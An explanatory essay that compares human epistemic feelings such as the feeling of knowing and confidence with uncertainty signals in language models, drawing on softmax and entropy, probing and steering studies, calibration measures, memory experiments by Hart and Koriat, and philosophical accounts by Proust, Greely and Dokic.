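# Whether language model uncertainty signals are functional epistemic feelings

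## What is being compared: feelings of knowing and model uncertainty

An epistemic feeling is a feeling about one's own thinking. For example, a woman meets a former colleague and cannot recall his name, but feels sure that she knows it. This feeling leads her to keep searching her memory, whereas she would not try to recall a stranger's name.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also favor one answer more strongly on some questions than on others. Suppose a user asks a model for the home town of a minor nineteenth-century composer. The model puts about half of its probability on Vienna, less on Prague and the rest on Graz, and then writes "Vienna". The user would see the same word if Vienna had received 99 percent. But the model's computation did contain the spread of probability across the three cities, and a spread like this often accompanies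 a wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about whether such signals do for a model what the feeling does for the woman on the train. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that language models "lack metacognition entirely", where metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) conclude nearly the opposite in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, based on experiments with two openly available models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of the disagreement is about words. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found mixed results and no agreed definition of metacognition for models.

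### Epistemic feelings

Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014), in *Epistemic Feelings, Epistemic Emotions*, define epistemic feelings as feelings about the subject's own mental capacities and processes. Hunger is about the body, and a feeling that it is going to rain is about the world, so neither counts. They list about twenty candidates, without claiming that every one is genuine. These are the main ones:

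- The feeling of knowing comes before the answer does. A quiz-show contestant presses the buzzer because the answer seems within reach.
- The tip-of-the-tongue state follows a failed attempt at recall, when the missing word still seems about to arrive.
- The feeling of confidence attaches to a memory or judgement that one already has.
- The feeling of rightness is the sense that a piece of reasoning or recall has succeeded.
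- The feeling of error is the sense that it has gone wrong, often with no evidence in view, as after a long sum.
- The feeling of uncertainty is an awareness that one's information is imprecise.
- The feeling of familiarity is the sense of having met something before, whether or not one has.
- The feeling of difficulty is a sense of how hard a task is.
- The feeling of forgetting is the sense of having forgotten something, before one knows what.

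Timing matters when comparing these feelings with model signals. Before retrieval, the feeling of knowing bears on whether a person relies on memory or looks elsewhere. After retrieval, feelings of rightness and error inform her decision to accept or reject what she retrieved. A model's probability distribution over possible first words likewise exists before the answer is complete, while an estimate of whether a finished answer is right can only come afterwards. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian point out that the feeling of knowing concerns whether one can retrieve information, not whether that information is true. Researchers who score a model's signal against correct answers are therefore measuring something closer to confidence or rightness, even when they call it a "feeling of knowing".

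Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian define a feeling as a conscious experience with phenomenal character, which means there is something it is like to have it. A state that nobody feels is therefore not an epistemic feeling, however useful it is. But they also give epistemic feelings a role, which is to help a person cope with uncertainty about her own mind, and researchers can study this role separately. A functional epistemic feeling is a state that plays this role, whether or not it is conscious. Experiments on a model's behaviour and activations can test whether it has such a state, but neither a positive nor a negative result would by itself settle whether the model feels anything. Whether playing the role is enough to make a state an epistemic feeling is a separate philosophical dispute.

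### How a language model produces a token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It converts each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers at any intermediate stage are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

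hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + MLPₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP term (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms what is already at that position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel shared by all the model's components. Later layers can use what earlier layers add to the stream. Later positions can also use information from earlier ones, but not the reverse. If a model does evaluate its answers, the result could therefore be stored at a token just after the answer and influence what the model writes next.

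*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model, after its last layer, rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of these exponentials. Suppose Vienna, Prague and Graz have logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and every other token has a logit low enough to ignore. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 2.72, which add up to 14.59, so the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

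In the last step, the program chooses a token. In sampling, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) takes as the standard case, it draws one at random according to these probabilities. In greedy decoding, it takes the most likely one. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) turns the spread of probability at this step, a form of entropy, into a confidence score. The score is computed over the 100 most likely candidates for the answer's first content-bearing token. It runs from 0, when the candidates are equally probable, to 1, when a single token has all the probability. Computing it requires only one greedy run. But the researcher computes this number, and the calculation doesn't show that the model uses it.

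### What probes and steering can show

Researchers often study what a model's activations contain by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether the answer is right. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the property can be decoded from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this does not show that later layers use the information. The probe may also have picked up something that only accompanies the property, such as obscure names, which might accompany wrong answers. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success with the real labels means little. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the probe may be too weak to find information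 that is there.

Activation steering tests for causal influence. Researchers add a vector v to the residual stream while the model runs, changing the activation h to h + αv, where α sets the strength, and observe how the output changes. A common choice for v is the average difference between activations in two conditions, such as confident and unconfident answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used steering to decide between two accounts of the confidence that models state on request. The model either computes a figure when asked or retrieves an estimate it stored as it finished the answer. Steering had an effect at the last token of the answer but not at the first, which fits the storage account. Such a result is evidence of causal influence, and Barez and colleagues warn against reading more into it. The added vector may disturb several things at once, and a direction that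 works for one model or task may fail on another.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe can read from a model's activations with the features that drive its answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to respond deceptively, and recorded whether it answered True or False. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate parts, they extracted 16,384 features. They ranked these by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1 percent for random ones. When the researchers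 ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12 percent for features high on both lists and 8.5 percent for those high only on the probe list. The study used one probe on one model, so the exact overlap may not carry over to confidence signals.

In one run on 800 statements, the intervention changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. It pushed the model towards "False" and did not make it more accurate. Steering experiments on confidence also have to distinguish a change in the model's answer from a change in its assessment of that answer.

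### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. With perfect calibration, 75 percent of the answers given with 75 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

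A signal can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Take 200 invented answers:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65 | 35 |
| 75% | 75 | 25 |

Calibration here is perfect. The AUROC compares each of the 140 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 75 × 35 = 2,625 of them. Another 4,150 pairs are tied, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (2,625 + 2,075) / 8,400, or 0.56, so a model that withheld its less confident answers would gain very little. Conversely, a signal that gave 95 percent to every right answer and 90 percent to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration.

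Real signals show milder versions of this. Steyvers and Peters present data in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but was overconfident. Kumaran and colleagues compared two signals in Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. Log-probability confidence, which comes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, had an AUROC of 0.76, and verbal confidence, which the model states when asked, had 0.74. Their expected calibration errors (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into bands of similar confidence) were 0.20 and 0.13. Log-probability confidence therefore discriminated slightly better but was clearly worse calibrated. Discrimination is the more basic property for deciding when to hold back an answer, because rescaling the numbers can repair poor calibration but can't separate answers to which the signal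 gave the same value.

### First-order and second-order signals

A first-order signal is part of the process that selects the answer. The probability of 0.51 that the model assigned to Vienna is an example, because it led the model to choose Vienna and also serves as a measure of confidence. A low probability may be a good reason to abstain. But under greedy decoding, the signal can never favour another answer, such as Prague, over the one the model gave, because the model always writes the token with the highest probability.

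A second-order signal comes from a partly separate evaluation, whose result can conflict with the choice. Kumaran and colleagues compare the difference to that between recall and recognition. Someone may say the wrong name and recognise the mistake as soon as she hears it. The equivalent in a model would be a computation that takes the question and the finished answer "Vienna" and detects that they fit poorly.

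*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) requires second-order computation to represent something about the model's own task-related representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". An evaluation could disagree with an answer without representing anything about how the answer was produced, so the partial independence that Kumaran and colleagues look for is a weaker condition. It may also be a fairer one for this comparison, because Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian hold that human epistemic feelings do not represent mental states as mental states either.

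### Four tests

Each of the tests below checks one part of what an epistemic feeling does. They start from the psychologists Nelson and Narens's 1990 framework, in which monitoring forms a signal about one's own cognition and control acts on that signal.

1. The signal tracks reliability. It should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, on questions that played no part in constructing it. First-order and second-order signals can both pass.

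2. The signal is available to metacognitive control, meaning that the model itself uses it to decide whether to answer, search, rethink or abstain. An engineer who reads a probe and then overrides the model has built a useful device, but the control is the engineer's. Liu and colleagues make this point about a probe that improved decisions on when to use tools. They also report that models which predict their own success better than chance often fail to change strategy accordingly.

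3. The signal is integrated with other information. The quiz-show contestant loses points for buzzing and then failing to answer, so a faint feeling of knowing may justify a press when she is far behind and not when she is narrowly ahead. In a model, the same level of doubt should lead to different actions when the cost of an error changes, and a document that bears on the answer should shift the doubt itself. A signal that fed a single fixed response would look more like a reflex.

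4. The signal supports report. What the model states about its confidence should depend on the signal. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* denies that this ever happens and treats "I'm not sure" as a mere linguistic construction. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position, that models appear to hold internal uncertainty signals and often convey them badly. If that is right, a model could pass the other three tests and fail this one, and asking it how sure it is would be a poor way of finding out.

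## How epistemic feelings arise and guide thought in humans

The woman who cannot recall her former colleague's name cannot check her feeling that she knows it, because she doesn't have the name to check it against. Feelings like hers are still right more often than chance. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) showed this in two small experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, and its procedure became the usual way to study the feeling of knowing.

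A participant first tries to recall the answer to a question. If she fails, she judges whether she would recognise the answer, then takes a multiple-choice test on the same question. In an example from Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), the question is about the solar system and the options are Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. If the feeling carries information about her memory, she will choose correctly more often on questions where she felt that she knew the answer. Hart's participants did, and many later studies found the same, although the feeling is far from a perfect guide.

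### Direct access or inference

Hart proposed that memory contains a monitor that detects whether an item is stored. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to the directory on a computer disk, which shows whether a file exists without anyone having to open it. Such a monitor would let a person give up at once on names she never learned. Since it works separately from the search for a name, its reading should stay correct even when the search brings up the wrong one.

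The other possibility is that the woman has no directory and infers that she knows the name from clues, such as how familiar the man's face seems or how much else about him comes to mind. She may do this without intending to or noticing it.

Hart's result fits both accounts, since reading memory directly and making a decent inference from clues would each beat chance. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to change the clues without changing memory for the answer.

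### Familiarity with the question

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, did this with arithmetic. Their participants saw problems such as 23 × 27 repeatedly and gradually learned some of the answers. Each time, before answering, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. That is too little time to find the answer first, so the choice had to depend on a quicker impression. Participants had only 1.4 seconds to begin the answer if they chose to retrieve it, and 20 seconds if they chose to calculate, but correct retrievals earned far more.

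Participants mostly chose well. The researchers then switched the operator on some practised problems, so that participants now had to add a pair of numbers they had practised multiplying, or the reverse. Nobody had learned the answers to these problems, yet participants chose "retrieve" just as often as for the originals. The number of times they had seen a problem's parts predicted their choice better than their knowledge of its answer did.

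Direct access could still explain this if people mistook the altered problem for the old one and began to retrieve the old answer. In *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) tested this by making some problems familiar without teaching the answers. On five of every seven appearances of these problems, the screen went blank right after the participant had chosen between retrieving and calculating. The 20 participants in the analysis rarely knew the answers to these problems, but they chose "retrieve" as often as they did for normal problems they had looked at for the same total time. Across all problems, their choices still correlated strongly with what they could actually retrieve, averaging 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for an operation the researchers had invented.

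Schunn and colleagues also built a computer simulation of the choice, in which every number, problem and answer is a node in a network. Each node has a base strength B that depends on past exposure:

B = c · Σ tᵢ⁻ᵈ

Here tᵢ is the time since the i-th exposure, and c and d are constants. Each exposure adds to the strength, but its effect fades, quickly at first and then slowly. For example, if c = 1 and d = 0.5, a problem that someone saw one minute ago and four minutes ago has a strength of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while one that she saw only four minutes ago has a strength of 0.5. Seeing the problem again briefly raises its node's activation, and the simulated person chooses "retrieve" or "calculate" based on that activation. Activation flows from the numbers to the problem and then to the answer, which may explain how a person can sense that a problem is familiar before she has its answer.

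Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar result with word pairs. In two experiments, participants who had earlier rated the first word of a pair for pleasantness felt more strongly that they knew the second word, but were no better at recalling it. Generating the second word, instead of just reading it, improved recall but did not change the feeling. If the feeling came from direct access to the stored word, generating that word should have strengthened it, and rating the first word should not have.

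### What comes to mind during the search

People can tell almost at once whether a question is familiar. A longer search of memory brings up other material, such as a first letter or a related name. In his accessibility account, Koriat argues that this material drives the feeling of knowing even when the search fails, and that the feeling is stronger when more material comes to mind and when it comes more easily. He argues that wrong fragments strengthen the feeling too, because a person cannot directly tell them from right ones.

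To test this, Koriat asked 30 students to memorise strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, each shown for one second. They then named ink colours for 18 seconds as a distraction before reporting as many letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter cancelled the points for that trial, so students had a reason to report only letters they thought were correct. They next rated from 0 to 100 their chance of recognising the string, and finally tried to pick it out of eight strings, where guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time.

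| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing | Correct recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0 |

The feeling grew stronger with the total number of letters students reported. To isolate the effect of wrong letters, Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters. The average feeling was stronger where students had reported more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, but recognition was worse in 15 of 19. On two trials, a student confidently reported four wrong letters, and both times the letters were the full string from the previous trial. The average rating on those two trials was 90.

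The feeling was nevertheless useful, because 88.8 percent of the letters students reported were correct. A student who counted what came to mind would do well without checking whether it was correct. In Koriat's view, the feeling's accuracy therefore reflects how good people's memories are more than how well they monitor them. The same count will mislead people on questions that tend to bring up wrong information.

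Koriat chose nonsense strings because they give people nothing to reason about. With real knowledge, someone can also evaluate what comes to mind, and may realise that the name she keeps thinking of belongs to the brother of the man she is trying to name. Koriat would call her conclusion a judgement of knowing, not a feeling. But accessibility also affects the feeling of knowing for ordinary questions. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995), he sorted general-knowledge questions by how readily they bring some answer to mind. The feeling was stronger for questions that did so more readily, regardless of whether people later recognised the right answer.

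Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) combine the familiarity and accessibility accounts by proposing that familiarity shapes the feeling of knowing first. If familiarity is high enough, the person keeps searching memory, and the feeling then depends on how much comes to mind.

### Confidence as agreement among considerations

Once people have an answer, they can judge how sure they are of it. In an early study, Koriat gave people pairs of opposites from languages they had never heard of, such as *tuun* and *luk*, and asked which word meant "deep" and which meant "shallow". They did better than chance, perhaps because some sounds suit some meanings. More puzzlingly, they seemed to have some sense of when they were right, since they were correct on 53.6 percent of the matches they called wild guesses and 65.9 percent of those they thought reasonably likely to be right.

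In a follow-up study, Koriat deliberately included many word pairs for which most people choose the wrong match. On these pairs, people were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Their confidence tracked how popular an answer was. This explained the first study's result, because the popular answers there had usually been correct.

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains how this could happen in someone who doesn't know other people's answers. A person choosing between two options samples considerations from memory, including hunches and associations, and picks the option that most of them favour. Her confidence then depends on how strongly they agreed. She judges this from traces the decision left behind, such as how long it took and how much conflict she felt, rather than by reviewing the considerations. Consistent with this,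 people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident in it than people who had to list one. The extra reasons supported the answer but were hard to find.

Koriat compares the process to a statistical test, in which a researcher trusts a result more if the observations in her sample agree. Accessibility corresponds to sample size in this comparison.

The theory predicts high confidence in shared errors because people draw their considerations from much the same pool. Suppose people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and 70 percent of the considerations in the pool favour Sydney, which is larger and more famous. Each person draws seven at random and goes with the majority. By the binomial formula, 87 percent of people will choose Sydney, with an average of 5.2 of their seven considerations supporting it. The other 13 percent will choose Canberra,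 with an average of only 4.3 supporting it. So the people who are wrong will be more confident than the people who are right. If the pool had favoured Canberra to the same degree, the numbers would be the same and confidence would look like a good guide to the truth.

These figures are invented, and they leave out anyone who remembers the answer from school. But Koriat found the predicted difference between majority and minority choices in several kinds of task, and *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) reviews evidence for it from different domains. The theory also gives a reason for overconfidence. People sense roughly how likely they would be to give the same answer again, and they can give the same wrong answer very consistently.

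### From feeling to action

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which provides the framework behind the four tests, describes how such feelings affect what a person does next. It divides thinking into an object level, which does work such as searching memory or learning a list, and a meta level, which holds a simplified model of how that work is going. Monitoring sends information up to update the meta level's model, while control sends information down to start, continue or stop the work. Nelson and Narens also describe monitoring without control, which they compare to a spy who learns everything about a system and changes nothing in it. A signal that a probe can read but the language model never uses would also be a case of monitoring without control.

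For the woman trying to recall a name, the loop starts with a quick feeling of knowing, before any search. She starts searching only if the feeling is strong, and each failed attempt brings up new material that revises it. She stops when she has an answer she trusts or when the feeling has faded. Nelson, Gerler and Narens found part of this pattern in their data. People searched longer when their feeling of knowing was stronger, but only on questions where they ended with no answer. When they ended with a wrong guess, the relation disappeared or reversed, perhaps because a plausible guess ends the search however strong the initial feeling was.

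People act on their feelings of knowing, so an inaccurate feeling leads to bad decisions. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were certain they would recall it. They later recalled 49 percent of the items. One likely reason is that an item they had just read was still in short-term memory, so they felt sure of it, but they had forgotten it by the time of the test.

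Behaviour can also influence epistemic feelings. Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson (2006) present evidence that people use the results of controlling their own thinking, such as the effort they spent, as clues to how well they have learned something. A learner who notices that she has spent a long time on an item may conclude that she will probably forget it. Her feeling is then partly an effect of her behaviour, and it can still influence what she does next.

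Experiments on reasoning test control in a situation closer to that of language models, because the person already has an answer and must decide whether to keep it. Valerie Thompson, who co-wrote a review of this field (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017), developed a two-response procedure with her colleagues. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then take as long as they like before giving a final answer. In a well-known puzzle, for example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first answer that the ball costs ten cents. Someone who finds this obviously right will move on, while someone with a slight doubt may check the sum and arrive at five cents. Across their experiments, Thompson and her colleagues found that the weaker the feeling of rightness, the longer people spent rethinking and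 the more often they changed their answer.

This is a correlation, and a hard problem might cause both the weak feeling and the long rethinking. To show that the feeling itself matters, a researcher would have to change it while keeping the problem the same, much as activation steering tries to do in a language model. The arithmetic experiments come closer to this, because extra exposure to a problem made people choose "retrieve" without making them more likely to know the answer. But the choice was also the only measure of the feeling, so the experiments cannot show that the feeling caused the choice.

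### Why a statistical origin does not disqualify a signal

A statistical origin does not by itself disqualify a model's uncertainty from being compared with an epistemic feeling, because human epistemic feelings can also be described as statistical. In the simulation by Schunn and colleagues, a weighted sum of past exposures represents the feeling of knowing. In Koriat's experiment, the feeling followed the number of letters that came to mind, including wrong ones, and in his theory, confidence follows the agreement within a small sample. Being confidently wrong about popular misconceptions does not by itself disqualify a model either, since people make the same mistake.

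This reply depends on the inferential account being correct. If people had the monitor Hart imagined, their feelings would have a source that a probability distribution lacks. Koriat reports that most metacognition researchers favor the inferential account, and the experiments on familiarity and wrong letters are hard to explain without it. But those experiments cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly word pairs, arithmetic and nonsense strings.

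The reply removes one objection but doesn't show that any model signal functions as a feeling. The statistics in Koriat's theory arise during a single attempt at a question, inside a person who can act on them. Semantic entropy, like self-consistency, measures agreement within a sample, but a researcher usually computes it by running the model many times, and the model may have no access to the result. A critic may add that people consciously feel the outcome, but this matters only if epistemic feelings have to be conscious.

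Human epistemic feelings also appear to depend partly on the process that produces the answer. Requiring a model's evaluator to be wholly separate from that process would therefore set a stricter standard than humans seem to meet. Koriat describes the feeling of knowing as "parasitic on" retrieval, so when retrieval goes wrong, the feeling tends to go wrong too. This makes it more like a first-order signal than Kumaran and colleagues' comparison with recognising one's own mistake would suggest. Human feelings are still more independent of the answer than the probability of a model's chosen token is. People can feel that they know a name they have failed to produce, and in Koriat's theory, confidence depends on the time and effort a choice took as well as on the balance of considerations that decided it.

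## What a state must do or be to count as an epistemic feeling

Philosophers disagree about what an epistemic feeling is, even in humans, and whether a language model could have anything like one depends partly on the definition. *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernandez Velasco and Loev, 2024) quotes several. De Sousa counts any feeling that enters into inquiry and knowledge, and Clore speaks of "feelings about knowing". An astronomer's curiosity about a new comet would qualify under de Sousa's definition but arguably not under Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian's, because it is about the comet rather than her own mind.

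Philosophers also disagree about whether an epistemic feeling has to involve the body, and whether a creature needs to understand anything about minds to have one. A signal in a model could therefore meet one philosopher's conditions but not another's.

### Feelings about something missing

A man leaving the house feels that he has forgotten something. He finds his keys in his pocket, but the feeling stays until he notices his umbrella by the door. *The Nature of Epistemic Feelings* (Arango-Muñoz, 2014) uses cases like this to show that a feeling can be about something the person cannot identify.

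He regards epistemic feelings as conscious experiences with intentional content, meaning they are about something. That content consists of a valence (the feeling's positive or negative quality) and an object (here, the umbrella). The man is aware of the valence but not yet of the object. Someone who feels confident that the capital of Serbia is Belgrade is aware of both, because she already has the answer in mind.

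Arango-Muñoz uses the missing object to argue against the view that an epistemic feeling is simply a belief about one's own mind. On a standard account, a person who sees rain forms such a belief by adding "I see that" to the content of her experience, "it's raining". She cannot do the same with a name she has failed to recall, because she has no content to start from. Arango-Muñoz concludes that the feeling comes first and can lead to the belief that she knows the name. It can also lead to action without any such belief, since the man may pat his pockets without forming a thought about his memory.

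This argument works only if people form beliefs about their own minds in the standard way. The woman could instead reason that she worked with the man for years and so must know his name. A defender of the belief view could say that the feeling of knowing is a very fast version of this reasoning.

Arango-Muñoz also thinks some epistemic feelings require concepts. In his view, infants and animals can feel certain or uncertain, but only someone with the concept of forgetting can have the feeling of forgetting. He cites an experiment in which Koriat, Bjork and colleagues gave people 60 word pairs to study. Each person predicted how many pairs they would remember after ten minutes, a day or a week. The predictions hardly depended on the interval unless people considered several intervals at once or predicted forgetting instead of remembering.

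This is good evidence that concepts affect predictions but weaker evidence that they affect feelings, since the participants may have felt the same and reasoned differently. Similarly, when rewording a prompt changes a model's stated confidence, it may have changed only how the model arrives at a number.

### Evaluation without concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust proposes in *The Representational Structure of Feelings* (2015) that every feeling is the consciously experienced output of a comparator. A comparator is the part of a control system that compares the current state with a target or expected one. In a thermostat, it compares the room's temperature with the set temperature, and the difference determines whether the heating comes on. On Proust's account, thirst reflects a departure from the body's expected condition, and a feeling of knowing reflects how the search for a memory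 is going compared with how such searches usually go.

Proust writes out the content of a feeling as a list. For a strong feeling of knowing, it would look roughly like this:

remembering: [time = soon], [valence = +], [intensity = 0.8], [motivation to act of degree d, following action program a]

The first entry is an affordance, Proust's term for an opportunity that a creature senses, here the opportunity to remember. For the woman trying to recall her colleague's name, the list describes a strong positive sense that the name is coming and an urge to keep searching. The degree d depends on her mood and physical condition as well as on the valence and intensity, so she may give up when tired even though the feeling is strong.

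Nothing on the list refers to memory or knowledge as such, and Proust calls this kind of content nonconceptual. A monkey could have a feeling with this content without being able to think about its own memory. A state can therefore count as an epistemic feeling even if the animal that has it cannot report it, as monkeys cannot. An adult who reports her feelings has to translate them into concepts, which may add to them or distort them.

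*How Does Metacognition Work?* (Proust, 2016) explains how a brain could evaluate a thought without examining its content. It cites single-neuron recordings from rats making perceptual decisions. The useful cues were how soon the neural activity began and how intense and coherent it was. Activity that stayed incoherent predicted failure. In the same way, someone can tell that a phone line is bad without understanding the caller's language. Token entropy is a similar cue, since a researcher can calculate it without knowing what the tokens mean.

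Proust also has to explain which evaluations count as metacognitive, because bodies and brains contain many comparators. A commenter on her 2016 post asked whether seeing darkness is metacognitive, given that people in the dark slow down or turn on a light. Proust replied that it is not, because someone can learn to press a switch whenever it is dark without assessing her chances of seeing properly. Squinting does count because it is part of an attempt to see better, whereas the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light is excluded because it protects the eye. A model that declines every question containing an obscure name might likewise be responding to the name alone, without evaluating its own answer.

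Proust also claims that beliefs cannot change a metacognitive feeling, although they can stop a person from acting on it. She cites an experiment by Nussinson and Koriat in which people rated how hard anagrams would be for others to solve. People rated anagrams as easier when they were shown the solutions. After the researchers explained this bias, people corrected their ratings, but the bias returned when they had to judge quickly which of two anagrams was harder. Proust infers that the sense of ease had been there all along. The explanation may instead have weakened it, but not enough to affect quick judgements.

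If Proust is right, researchers should distinguish two kinds of new information when they test whether a model integrates its signal with other information. A document about the composer should change the signal, because it changes how the model produces its answer. Telling the model that it tends to be overconfident about composers is more like warning people about the anagrams. A human-like system might then act more cautiously while the signal stayed the same.

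### Greely's objections

Philosophers call Proust's position evaluativism. In *Epistemic Feelings, Metacognition, and the Lima Problem*, Greely (2021) defines it as the view that epistemic feelings belong to a distinct, primitive mechanism that works from its own inputs. These inputs are cues that correlate with mental content the person cannot access directly. Greely calls the view "unmotivated, unsupported, and ill-conceived".

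One of Greely's complaints is that some of the evaluativists' evidence measures the wrong thing. They cite experiments by Whittlesea and Williams to show that fluency, the ease with which someone processes an item, produces a feeling of familiarity. But the experiments measured how often people wrongly said they had seen an item before. Greely points out that this is an error in the recognition task itself and does not measure how people evaluated their own performance.

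He also notes, following Schwartz and Metcalfe, that people could use partial information as a cue even if they had direct access to memory. Partial access to a stored name, for example, might bring its first letter to mind. This weakens one argument for evaluativism, but it doesn't explain why wrong letters strengthened the feeling in Koriat's experiment with consonant strings.

Greely also discusses a model of decision-making in which evidence builds up until it reaches a criterion, and each level of confidence has its own criterion. Better evidence tends to reach a higher criterion in a given time, so a person's confidence depends on the quality of her evidence even though she has no direct access to that quality.

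If human confidence works like this, the evaluation again comes from the same process as the answer. But if Proust is right, the probability of the chosen token is at most an input to something like a feeling, and researchers still have to find a mechanism that evaluates that probability.

In his dissertation, *Nonconceptual Metacognition*, Greely defines a metacognitive state as one that has another mental state or process as its object. He argues that creatures without mental concepts can meet this condition by distinguishing what they perceive from what they imagine or remember. Proust (2019) objects to defining metacognition as second-order, because that definition would settle a question that researchers ought to investigate.

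The dispute also matters outside memory research. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea asks what makes reasoning more than a series of thoughts that cause one another. Someone who draws an inference appreciates, to some degree, that the conclusion follows from the premises. Shea argues that neither first-order processes nor second-order beliefs explain this well, and that an epistemic feeling could. A comparable state in a language model would respond to how well an answer fits the question, but would not need to include a thought such as "my answer is well supported".

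### Bodily feelings and feelings about the world

Dokic gives the body a larger role. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian describe his account as the "water diviner" model. A diviner feels a change in his body when he walks over underground water. The sensation is about his body, but if it reliably occurs above water, he can use it to find water. Dokic holds that the feeling of knowing is likewise a bodily sensation, one that reliably accompanies having the information in memory.

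Dokic (2012) notes in *Seeds of Self-Knowledge* that people can use judgements based on feelings as first premises, or starting points, when reasoning about what to believe or do. The woman may take it as given that she knows the name and conclude that she should keep trying.

Dokic's account leaves a gap between having a bodily sensation and believing that one knows a name. Arango-Muñoz fills it with learned rules. One rule might lead a person with a feeling of knowing to search her memory, and a separate rule might lead her to believe that she can remember. Training might likewise teach a model to look something up when a signal is low without teaching it to say that it is unsure.

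According to Greely, Peter Carruthers holds that epistemic feelings have no metacognitive content, and suggests that in the feeling of knowing, memory directly influences action. On this view, the woman keeps searching because of the state of her memory, and nothing in her has to evaluate that state first. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, also argue that psychologists have been too quick to interpret animal behaviour as metacognitive.

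On this view, a language model's state of doubt about where the composer lived would not also have to be about the model to count as an epistemic feeling. But finding such a state would no longer be evidence that the model monitors itself.

Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock (2024), in *A Fitting Definition of Epistemic Emotions*, offer another way to explain what makes a state epistemic. They define epistemic emotions, such as surprise and curiosity, by when they are fitting. Fear is fitting when something is dangerous, while an epistemic emotion's fittingness depends in a distinctive way on an epistemic evaluation, such as whether something is well supported by the evidence. If the same idea applies to confidence, a person's confidence in "Vienna" could be epistemic simply because it is not fitting when her evidence is poor.

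### Whether the function needs the experience

Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian define epistemic feelings as conscious, so an unconscious feeling of knowing would be a contradiction, although they allow that emotions can be unconscious. Their definition leaves open whether an unconscious state could perform the same function.

In Koriat's (2000) account, conscious feelings link the automatic inferences that produce them to a person's deliberate actions. For example, a woman who feels that she knows a name, but has no idea why she feels this, can use the feeling to decide whether to keep trying to recall it or ask a friend.

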